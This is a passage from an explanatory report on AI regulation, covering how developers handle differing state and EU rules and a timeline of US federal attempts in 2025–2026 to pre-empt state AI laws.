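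### When states and countries have different rules

A company that faces different rules in different markets can follow the strictest rules everywhere, make separate versions, or leave some markets. The law professor Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through companies that apply them worldwide. This effect is most likely when the EU market is too big to give up and separate versions are expensive.

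Safety training is hard to limit to one jurisdiction. A developer that trains a model to satisfy New York's rules has a safer model in Texas too, and would have to pay extra to make a less safe version. Monitoring and reporting are easier to limit. For example, a company can send Europe's AI Office a full safety report and publish only a summary elsewhere.

Small states have less influence. In the running example, a requirement to spend $230 million leaves the developer with the $2 billion stake about $81 million worse off. If only one state imposes it, and the developer earns $50 million there, the developer will leave rather than comply. Even a large market can lose products. Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold an upcoming model from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports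 a warning from Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, that the cost of inconsistent rules across American states would hit small businesses especially hard.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

The US Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. By the end of November 2026 it had not done so for AI, despite more than a year of pressure from the White House and much of the industry.

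| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, inside a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order that set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones | An order can't repeal a state law |
| March 2026 | A White House framework asking for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | A recommendation to Congress |
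| June 2026 | A draft House bill with a three-year freeze on state rules about how companies build AI | Its sponsors introduced a narrower bill in July |
| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission proposal stating that federal rules already override conflicting state AI laws | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | One sponsor is rewriting it |

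Federal pressure has still affected state laws. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, a transparency bill much like California's law failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

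Supporters of pre-empting state AI laws with one national rule point to the number of state bills. Schruers's trade group, CCIA, counted 1,134 in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimates that pre-emption would bring the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

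In return for the freeze, the June draft would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is far stricter than any state law. But the audit requirement would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, called three years "a lifetime in AI", and 203 state legislators opposed the freeze.

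The FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable law, so ordinary lawsuits could continue even where states lost the power to require audits. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed turning its limit on state rules into a floor, which would override weaker state rules but let states keep stricter ones. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

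Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which improves the floor's chances from January 2027. But the floor would leave in place many of the differences between states that companies want Congress to remove. President Trump could also veto it, and Democrats will be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.
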